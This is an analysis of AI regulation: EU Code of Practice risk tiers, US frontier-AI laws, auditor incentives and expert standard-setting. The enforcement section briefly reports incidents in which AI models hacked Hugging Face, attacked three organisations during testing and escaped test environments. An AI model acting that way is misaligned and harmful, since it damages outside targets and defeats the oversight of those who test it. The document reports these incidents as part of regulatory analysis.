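Millbrook must also have qualified outsiders test Rowan, unless it has searched for them and found none. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The exception is reasonable, since few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, according to the *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But Millbrook could offer so little money that nobody suitable applies. It would then have to account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, but the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give it.

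Finally, Millbrook can revise its tiers. It has to record what it changed and why, but the Code doesn't explicitly forbid moving a tier after seeing the test results.

The AI Office could challenge all of these choices. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. But if the Office accepted a weak criterion, outsiders might never find out. Providers have to publish their frameworks and reports only as summaries with sensitive details removed, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

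### Comparison with an earlier model

The Code reduces some of a provider's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. To qualify, the provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, though the provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must not know of any other difference that would make the new model materially riskier. If the model qualifies for a particular risk, its provider doesn't need external evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

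The clause makes sense for a family of models. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos calls it broad and gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the developer has shown that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, repeating every test on Sonnet would add little.

However, the comparison is only as good as the reference model. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as one without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the provider knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The leading models of late 2026 are too capable to benefit from a comparison with models that old, but a smaller model might.

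Small increases can also add up, as they can under any rule that compares each model only with its predecessor. The Code appears to let each version of Rowan serve as the reference for the next, provided the earlier version has completed the assessment process with the reduced duties. The AI Office could prevent this by insisting that Millbrook compare every version with the first.

The Code also exempts a model from its security duties if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. So when one company releases a powerful model for download, the Code no longer requires providers of weaker models to protect theirs from theft.

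### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on sale when the duties began, it must wait until August 2027 (AICEP, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself and order providers to correct problems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also restrict access to a model and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

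The AI Office sent its first requests for information that August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Another asked about safety, security, monitoring and independent external evaluations. The answers about evaluations could show how often providers use the exceptions in the Code.

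Incidents that summer increased the pressure on the Commission to act. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission then asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response.

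These incidents may fall outside the Act. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

In early December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet ruled on whether either company's acceptance criteria were too weak.

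Investigators need time to gather facts, so four months without a decision isn't evidence of leniency. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission has a political reason to be cautious. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

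The Commission will also struggle to detect weak criteria if it relies on what providers report. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results.

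### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many hiring tools. Help Net Security reports that these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The AI Office still began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material.

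Postponing a rule doesn't in itself lower its standard. A hiring tool that falls short of the high-risk rules today will still fall short in December 2027 unless its provider improves it. Under a lower standard, the same tool could pass and stay on sale indefinitely. A delay causes harm only before the new date, although that harm can be serious for people whom a biased tool rejects.

Delaying a standard and lowering it are easy to confuse because regulators sometimes grant extra time by relaxing a threshold, as the EU did in its road test for diesel cars. The Omnibus postponed the dates instead, so no provider can present the delay as proof that its system met the standard. But if legislators kept extending the deadline, the effect would be much the same as having no standard.

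### Fixed pass marks or the provider's own criteria

A fixed pass mark would probably have become outdated quickly. If the Code had limited models in July 2025 to completing half of a particular set of hacking tasks, those tasks might have become too easy within a year to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. China's unchanged 90% pass mark has probably become outdated. The Code instead requires state-of-the-art testing, a requirement that becomes stricter as methods improve. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the Code will push leading companies towards safer practices.

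Evaluation science is also not developed enough to support many precise numerical thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum says there are no technical standards for testing the capabilities of advanced models and that assessors design their tests differently. The same model could therefore pass with one assessor and fail with another. This problem is real, although the Forum's members are AI companies, which benefit from flexible rules.

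However, a provider that writes its own criteria can make sure it meets them. Millbrook knows roughly what Rowan can do, so it can set the limit just above that level. When a later version reaches the limit, Millbrook can define a higher tier and argue that new safeguards make the risk acceptable. American states had a similar freedom when they set their own pass marks for reading, but they didn't let each school choose its own.

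The law's vagueness also makes it harder for the Office to object. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category that works poorly as a concrete threshold. If nobody can say how much risk is too much, Millbrook can defend a loose limit as one reasonable view among several.

The AI Office could reduce this problem without setting a permanent score. It may issue guidance on the Code and will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidance could name an ability that always calls for strong safeguards, such as giving a novice working help with an attack on a hospital, and let testers update the tasks that measure it. It could also tell providers to set their tiers before seeing the results. The Office could then compare providers' tiers and question any that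 were unusually loose. This comparison would not expose the problem if every provider set loose tiers, so the Office would also need to test some models itself.

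## Frontier AI laws and auditors in the United States

American rules for the most advanced ("frontier") models let developers set their own thresholds, much as European Union rules let them define their own risk tiers. The EU's AI Office can challenge a tier that is too loose, but American officials have less power to object.

| | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
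| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer, with fines for breaking the act | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer, with state oversight | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | An outside auditor, once a year | Passed by the legislature in May 2026 |
| White House accord | The developer | An outside auditor | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 |

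### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 uses fixed numbers only to define which companies and harms it covers. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The law's main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

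The act requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The act doesn't specify how capable a model must be before its developer has to hold it back. Before or when it releases a model, a developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

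Suppose Millbrook, the invented developer of Rowan, grows large enough to fall under the act. Its framework promises not to release a model that completes 10 or more of 20 hospital break-in tasks, and the newest Rowan completes 12. If Millbrook releases it anyway, the company breaks the law. If Millbrook first raises the limit to 15, it can release Rowan as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, which may be after the release. If Millbrook had set the limit at 15 from the start, it would have had no change to justify.

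SB 53 therefore penalizes a developer for breaking its commitments, but not for making weak ones. It does make some abuses harder, because it bars Millbrook from making materially false statements about its compliance and protects employees who report violations. Rivals and journalists can read the justification and ask why the limit rose just as Rowan reached it, although Millbrook may redact trade secrets and security details.

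*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and it produces evidence for later laws. This is a good argument against writing a permanent test score into a statute, but a less convincing one for letting developers judge themselves, because the approach also depends on someone verifying their claims.

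California dropped the most direct form of verification, a yearly independent audit, from SB 53 before the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, describes the version that included it. Large developers would have had to hire an auditor to assess whether they followed their own safety protocols, and the attorney general would have received the results. The audit would not have tested whether the protocols were strict enough.

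The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This standard was vague, but a court or official could have used it to overrule a developer's judgement. The final act is much closer to SB 53, which Ziosi says inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq.

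### How developers have revised their own thresholds

Anthropic made the best-known revision in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

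Anthropic's reason was that if one developer stops while its rivals continue, the public may be no safer, and the developer that cared enough to stop loses influence. This is a serious argument, but the condition makes the commitment depend on what other companies do. If every developer adopted it and several were tied for the lead, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models became.

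A law that bound all developers would remove this problem, and Anthropic has since asked for one. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified third parties to test the largest models under a legal mandate. In an essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that don't meet high safety standards. The proposal makes it less likely that Anthropic revised its policy only to avoid scrutiny. But it would also suit Anthropic, which can afford expensive tests more easily than its smaller rivals can.

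Google kept its safety commitment but changed the test it uses to apply it. Its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro gives results for two sets of hacking challenges, the original and a newer, more difficult one. The model solved nearly all the hard challenges in the original set but completed none in the newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached an alert threshold, meant as an early warning, but not the critical level at which its framework calls for stronger measures.

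There is a good case for the new challenges, because the old set was nearly saturated and success at short exercises may not mean that a model could help with a real attack. But harder tasks also make a test of dangerous abilities easier to pass, since a model is less likely to reach the critical level. A developer that replaces its challenges whenever a model masters them could postpone reaching that level indefinitely.

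To its credit, Google published both sets of results, so readers can see what difference the new challenges made. Such a change would be easier to judge if developers decided in advance what a near-perfect score on the old set would mean. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the developers have corrected a poor test or avoided an inconvenient result.

SB 53 would not forbid either kind of change. If a developer's framework under the act included a pledge to pause, the developer could remove the pledge by publishing the revised framework and its reasons for the change. If the framework described its tests only in general terms, switching to a new set of challenges might not even count as a material modification.

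### What auditors check in Illinois and under the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 adds the outside audit that California dropped. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the bill largely mirrors SB 53, but requires large frontier developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, describes material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and in the summer of 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it.

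This audit can catch a developer that secretly ignores its framework, but it would do little about Millbrook's higher limit. The auditor has to report whether Millbrook "substantially complied" with the act, and a model that completes 12 tasks is within a limit of 15. The auditor may recommend improvements to Millbrook's compliance procedures, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 15 is a sensible limit.

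In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of a federal bill that would go further, the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization twice a year to check compliance and assess whether the developer's framework was adequate. An auditor could then object that 15 was too high. But each private verifier would still decide what "adequate" means unless the government defined it.

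The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September 2026, relies on promises alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
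3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is short and sets no capability limit. The auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Millbrook intended its filter to block only the crudest requests, the filter would meet this standard by blocking only those. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method.

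The accord could still improve safety. A board committee that receives a critical audit will find it harder to claim ignorance later. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and if those meetings produce common thresholds, outsiders will be able to compare the companies. However, the companies would write the thresholds themselves and face no legal penalty for exceeding them. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

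### From competing private regulators to SB 813

California's SB 813 began with a more ambitious idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license the regulators, which would compete to find the best ways to achieve those outcomes. Hadfield and Clark thought that legislatures lacked the knowledge to write technical rules and that self-regulation failed to hold companies accountable to the public.

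This proposal protects against easy tests in two ways. It requires companies to use a regulator, so they can't avoid scrutiny by opting out. It also has the government decide what counts as success, so a private regulator can't attract customers by choosing an easier goal. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 includes neither protection.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how the bill changed. The early drafts called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations".

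| Version of SB 813 | Who would set the standard | What a developer would gain |
|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | Each private certifier, under a plan approved by the attorney general | A defence against claims for injury or property damage |
| Next draft | Each certifier, within minimum requirements from the attorney general | A presumption that it took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove |
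| June 2026 draft | A state commission, with minimum and advanced standards | A way to show that it exceeded the minimum |
| Enacted law | Each verification organization proposes its own metrics and methods | An audit that a court may consider, but that does not settle the case |

The first draft gave developers the strongest reason to look for a lenient certifier. If criminals used Larch to attack a hospital and the hospital sued, Larch's developer could have defended itself by showing that Larch was certified at the time. A certificate might then have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the certifier issuing it would also have written the requirements. The next draft weakened this protection by letting the hospital try to show that the developer was careless despite the certificate.

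The June 2026 draft would have had a public commission set the standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have had seven members, including two from AI businesses, an academic expert on AI safety and the attorney general or a representative. Its minimum standard would have tested whether a system complied with state law, and its advanced standard whether the system substantially exceeded the minimum and achieved demonstrable results. The scheme would still have been voluntary, but a developer could not have chosen a verifier with a lower standard, because every verifier would have used the commission's.

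Industry groups opposed the commission. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It also objected that the draft did not make clear whether the standards were advisory or would become binding in practice. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned of conflicting requirements in different states. These concerns are reasonable, but the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade groups had also objected to another auditing bill, arguing that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards. The two positions are consistent if the groups prefer national or international standards, but until such standards exist, auditors have no common threshold to apply.

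The enacted law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating verification organizations. It has no commission and no minimum or advanced standards. An applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency will convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law doesn't require the agency to set a pass mark or any developer to hire a verification organization.

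The committee had suggested working groups to address the Chamber's concern about expertise, so the change was not simply a concession to lobbying. But the committee wanted the groups to develop standards, while the final law requires them only to give input. The committee's version also kept both tiers.

Lawmakers also changed what an audit covers. An earlier draft defined it as a check on whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version covers "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. The earlier definition would have required an auditor to find out whether Larch helps intruders, but under the final one it may be enough to find that the developer has a procedure for testing this. Auditing a procedure is cheaper and more familiar to accountants, but it makes box-ticking more likely.

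*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls California's SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation. But LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) lists a Virginia framework for independent verification organizations as enacted in April. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, so California has not yet designated any organization.

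### How verifiers could compete by asking less

Suppose two verification organizations each charge $500,000 per audit, whatever the result. The first tests thoroughly and fails three of its ten clients, while the second is more lenient and fails none. If the three failed developers go to the second organization the next year, the first loses $1.5 million in fees and the lenient one earns more.

A developer can also benefit from shopping around even if no verifier is deliberately lenient. If an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each of three independent audits, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.8³). Unlimited retakes create the same problem. The developer can advertise the pass and withhold the other results, unless it is required to disclose every audit it commissioned.

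*Both eyes open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, examines which incentives would keep private regulators vigilant. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies. Bova and colleagues warn against rewarding a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour, which they call a bounty incentive. Thorough regulators then go unrewarded because companies learn to be careful with them, while companies cut corners with superficial regulators, which don't notice.

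In a hypothetical example, thorough testing costs a regulator $2 million more than superficial testing, and the government pays the regulator a $5 million bounty for each unsafe developer it catches. A thorough regulator whose clients behave well earns no bounty, so it ends up $2 million worse off than a superficial regulator that also earns none. Over time, regulators stop testing thoroughly.

Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. With the same figures, the thorough regulator receives $5 million and keeps $3 million after its extra costs. The superficial one keeps the full $5 million only if the government doesn't discover what it missed. If the government discovers half of these failures, the superficial one earns $2.5 million on average, which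 is less than the thorough regulator keeps.

In general, if the government pays a reward r, thorough testing costs an extra c, and the government discovers a missed failure with probability p, thorough testing pays when:

p × r > c

Here the government has to discover more than 40% of the failures, so it needs its own way of finding what private regulators missed and can't leave all the testing to them. This result comes from a model, not a real market, and companies may not know how hard a regulator is trying. But it identifies a weakness that banning bribes or success fees wouldn't fix.

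### The rules on conflicts of interest

SB 813 lets a developer pay a verification organization at market rates but bans the most obvious conflict of interest, which is making the payment or its amount depend on the result. The developer may not control the organization, and the agency will write procedures for suspending organizations that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their work.

A companion law, AB 1405, covers AI auditors in general. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not audit systems they helped to design or run. They also may not use staff who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit.

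The rule on auditors moving to the companies they audit became weaker. Earlier drafts banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bans them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for Larch's developer can therefore sign a favourable report and apply for a job there a few days later. De Chiara and Schwarz's model of regulatory capture describes this kind of incentive. However, few people can test advanced AI, and some might refuse to become auditors if a longer ban kept them out of the industry for a year.

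Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. This avoids duplicate rules, but the large accounting firms may also want to sell other services to the companies they audit, so their independence depends largely on how strictly those standards limit such work.

Neither law adopts anything like vigilant incentives. A verification organization can lose its designation for bad work, which could serve as the penalty in Bova and colleagues' model, but the laws don't require the agency to retest models that passed. Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate after it receives a complaint, much as New York City waits for complaints about hiring software. The audit report goes to the company that paid for it, so outsiders may not see enough to complain. The law does protect auditors' employees who report violations.

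SB 813 requires verification organizations to file annual reports that summarise their standards and methods and disclose relevant changes in their funding. The reports don't have to include pass rates. The state could learn more by collecting every result, including failures, and comparing the organizations. An unusually high pass rate would help the agency decide which models to test again, though it would not prove leniency, since an organization may attract the most careful developers.

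Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal, quoted in the committee's analysis, would address some of these problems. It calls for evaluators to publish their reviews and for government or pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer. Pooled funding would give evaluators less reason to pass a client in order to keep its business, as long as developers did not also choose their evaluator.

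### Who must act on the federal government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tested DeepSeek's models, could provide an outside standard for checking these private judgements. But it cannot approve or block a release. If CAISI finds that Larch helps intruders, Larch's developer still decides what to do about it.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a review of frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order as an important step (Fortune, 2026). On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finalised the framework for these tests, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026).

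Publishing the highest acceptable score on a hacking test would not reveal the test questions, which there are good reasons to keep secret. While the whole framework remains secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it contains such a threshold or whether officials have changed the threshold.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISSI. The test has 600 questions about work that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might have a harmful use.

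These results could help a regulator, but no rule specifies what score would be too dangerous or how often a model should refuse. Without a threshold, a model can't pass or fail, so the test can't be too easy to pass. Published results can still inform the public, as NAEP's did for American schools.

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the center no longer published its research and had no permanent head. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

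The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. The Great American AI Act would bring AI somewhat closer to that system by letting a federal center license verification organizations, review their audits and refer developers to the attorney general. The center would still check whether developers had followed the act and their own frameworks, so the draft would need another provision to let the center reject a threshold that was too easy.

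## What expert advice does to a threshold

An official who wants to reject a threshold as too easy needs some idea of where it should be. Exam boards have long asked panels of experts where to set passing scores, and their most common procedure shows how much freedom officials keep after receiving the advice.

### The Angoff method

William Angoff, an American testing specialist, described the method in 1971. For each question on a test, judges estimate the chance that a barely acceptable candidate would answer it correctly. To make this easier, Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, suggest that judges imagine 100 such candidates and decide how many would get the answer right. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects such a candidate to get, and the average of the judges' sums becomes the pass mark.

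A guide from AMEE, a medical education association, calls this the most popular way to set a standard. The American Board of Radiology, for example, uses a volunteer panel of doctors it has already certified, according to Babcock's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams*. When judges disagree on a question, they usually discuss it. One who gave a high estimate and one who gave a low estimate explain their reasons, and then all the judges may change their numbers.

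Suppose three judges assess a 100-question test and arrive at totals of 68, 72 and 76. The average is 72 and the standard deviation is 4. The standard error, which measures how far the average might move with a different set of judges, is 4/√3, or about 2.3. If the rules let an official subtract up to two standard errors from the average, the pass mark can fall to 67.4.

Lowering the pass mark from 72 to 67.4 matters most for candidates who deserve to fail. A candidate who would average 66, and whose scores typically vary by four points between sittings, passes about 7% of the time at the higher mark and about 36% at the lower one. The judges' average might equally have been too high or too low, so an official who lowers the mark in case it was too high could use the same reasoning to raise it to 76.6.

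A small panel lets the official lower the mark further. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges. With 12 judges who disagreed as much as these three, the standard error would be about 1.2, and the lowest permitted mark would be 69.7. Ricker instead treats the standard deviation of the judges' totals as the standard error, which would let the official lower the mark to 64.

Zieky and Perie insist that there is no "true" pass mark that even a perfect panel could discover. The judges' number is provisional, and officials may legitimately change it, for instance because they think failing a good candidate is worse than passing a bad one. The officials should record their reasons in enough detail for someone to reconstruct and defend the decision years later.

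NCME (2025), an American association of testing specialists, quotes a distinction between the passing score, which is a point on the scale, and the performance standard, which is the minimum acceptable level of performance. In the example, the official lowered the passing score but kept the description of an acceptable candidate the same, so a reader who saw only the description would not notice that the score had dropped.

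### A barely acceptable AI model

Radiologists have worked with many junior colleagues and can picture one who is only just good enough, but nobody has comparable experience of AI models that are only just safe enough. A panel would first have to define such a model by how much harm it is allowed to do. For Larch, the definition might be that novices using the model get into a clinic's network no more often than novices using a search engine. Researchers can test that by giving both groups the same task. The panel would then estimate how many of 100 models that only just meet the definition would refuse each request in the official test.

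The judges' estimates would probably be poor. A pupil who can do long division can almost certainly add, but a model may refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another, so a judge cannot infer much about how it will answer one question from how it answers another. Zieky and Perie think that even judgments about imaginary pupils need checking against real pupils' results.

Another of their methods, called contrasting groups, uses real candidates instead of imaginary ones. Judges examine the candidates without seeing their scores and sort them into qualified and unqualified. The pass mark is then based on the scores at which most candidates are qualified. An AI regulator could pay skilled teams to spend weeks attacking 20 existing models and sort them into safe and unsafe. If only two of the six models that score about 900 are judged safe, compared with five of the six that score about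 980, then a threshold of 900 is too low.

A simple majority may also be too low. It treats the two mistakes as equally bad, but Zieky and Perie point out that with airline pilots, passing an unqualified candidate is clearly worse than failing a qualified one. If selling an unsafe model does nine times as much damage as blocking a safe one, the regulator should pass a model only if at least 90% of models with its score prove safe.

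Judges also base their idea of what is acceptable on what they see. Zieky and Perie welcome this in schools because it stops a panel from demanding the impossible. With AI, it could make the test easier to pass. If every model on the market helps intruders, a panel that studies the market may come to regard some help as normal.

### The ozone limit of 2008

American air pollution law shows what can happen when an agency rejects a clear recommendation. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common pollutants to a level that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety". A scientific committee advises the EPA, which must explain any important departure from the advice.

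In October 2006 the 23 scientists on the committee's ozone panel unanimously recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million (ppm). The existing limit was 0.08 ppm, but EPA's *Final Revisions to the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2008) explains that rounding had in effect made it 0.084 ppm. In March 2008 the agency set the new limit at 0.075 ppm.

*State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, sets out the agency's reasons. The most direct evidence came from William Adams's controlled experiments, in which volunteers breathed ozone. The results were solid at 0.08 ppm, but at 0.06 ppm, at most six of 30 volunteers lost a tenth or more of their lung function. One of the agency's own advisers called the amount of data "pitiful", and another thought the losses might be normal variation.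 More than 250 population studies also linked ozone to illness, some at levels well below 0.075 ppm, but the agency was less sure that ozone itself was the cause at low levels. It concluded that a limit below 0.075 ppm was less likely to improve health and more likely to require unnecessary cuts.

These were real doubts about 0.060, but they were not reasons to choose 0.075 over 0.070. Adams had tested nothing between 0.06 and 0.08, so his results could not distinguish between those two levels. The choice depended on how large a margin of safety people with asthma should have, which is partly a question of values.

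Environmental groups and several states sued because they thought the limit was too weak. The court upheld the limit in July 2013, largely because of how the committee had written its advice. The committee had cited "overwhelming scientific evidence" for a limit no higher than 0.070 ppm, but it had not made clear whether it had found that people would suffer harm at 0.070 or preferred a wider margin of safety. The court wrote that if the committee had reported a finding of harm, the agency's general appeal to uncertainty would have been unacceptable. Because the disagreement might have been about policy, the court deferred to the agency.

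The agency did worse with its separate limit for protecting plants. It agreed with the committee that the best measure for plants was their total exposure over a season, but it reused the eight-hour health limit. It justified this by comparing the health limit with a seasonal level of 21 ppm-hours, although the committee had advised going no higher than 15. The court sent the plant limit back to the agency because the agency had never determined how much protection plants needed.

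The advice also helped the agency defeat a challenge from Mississippi and several industry groups, which had sued because they thought 0.075 was too strict. In rejecting their case, the court relied partly on the committee's unanimous view that science could not justify keeping 0.08.

By then EPA had a new head, Lisa Jackson, who also considered the 2008 limit too weak (Lazarus 2013). In 2010 EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* proposed a level within the committee's range, but the White House rejected the proposal, according to Troutman's *D.C. Circuit Defers to EPA Judgment on Ozone Standard* (2013). In October 2015, EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2015) revised the limit to 0.070 ppm, the weakest limit in the range the committee had recommended nine years earlier.

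### Who advises on AI

AI regulators have not yet had to reject a number as specific as the ozone committee's, because their advisers have rarely offered one. The EU chose independent chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of its code of practice. The chairs let each provider decide how much risk is acceptable, so if the AI Office accepts a weak limit, nobody can point to a number that the experts recommended.

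The EU's scientific panel could supply such figures. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the panel began in June 2026 with 60 experts. At least 80% must come from the EU and closely associated countries, with no more than three from any one country. If the panel issues an alert that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, the Commission can investigate. A third of the members (20 people) can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider. The AI Act requires members to be independent of AI providers and to publish their interests.

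These powers concern individual models, but the Act also asks the panel to help develop ways of testing what models can do. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed that a vetted group of independent researchers write and update standards for such tests. The standards would require strong elicitation, large enough samples and evidence that results apply outside the test. They cited Meta's safety evaluation of Llama 3 as an example of a weak test. Meta checked whether the model would produce harmful content on request, but not what it would do after someone cheaply removed its safeguards.

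Paskov and colleagues suggest that this group could sit within the scientific panel or the Act's Advisory Forum. The choice would affect its independence, because the panel consists of independent experts, whereas the forum includes organisations with a stake in the rules and has a permanent seat for the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN).

CEN and its sister bodies also have influence, because their committees write the technical standards for high-risk systems. Under the law, a company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Large companies can afford to send staff to years of committee meetings, but few universities or campaign groups can. Industry's share of the seats would still be only a rough guide to its influence, as with the companies that helped to draft China's standard.

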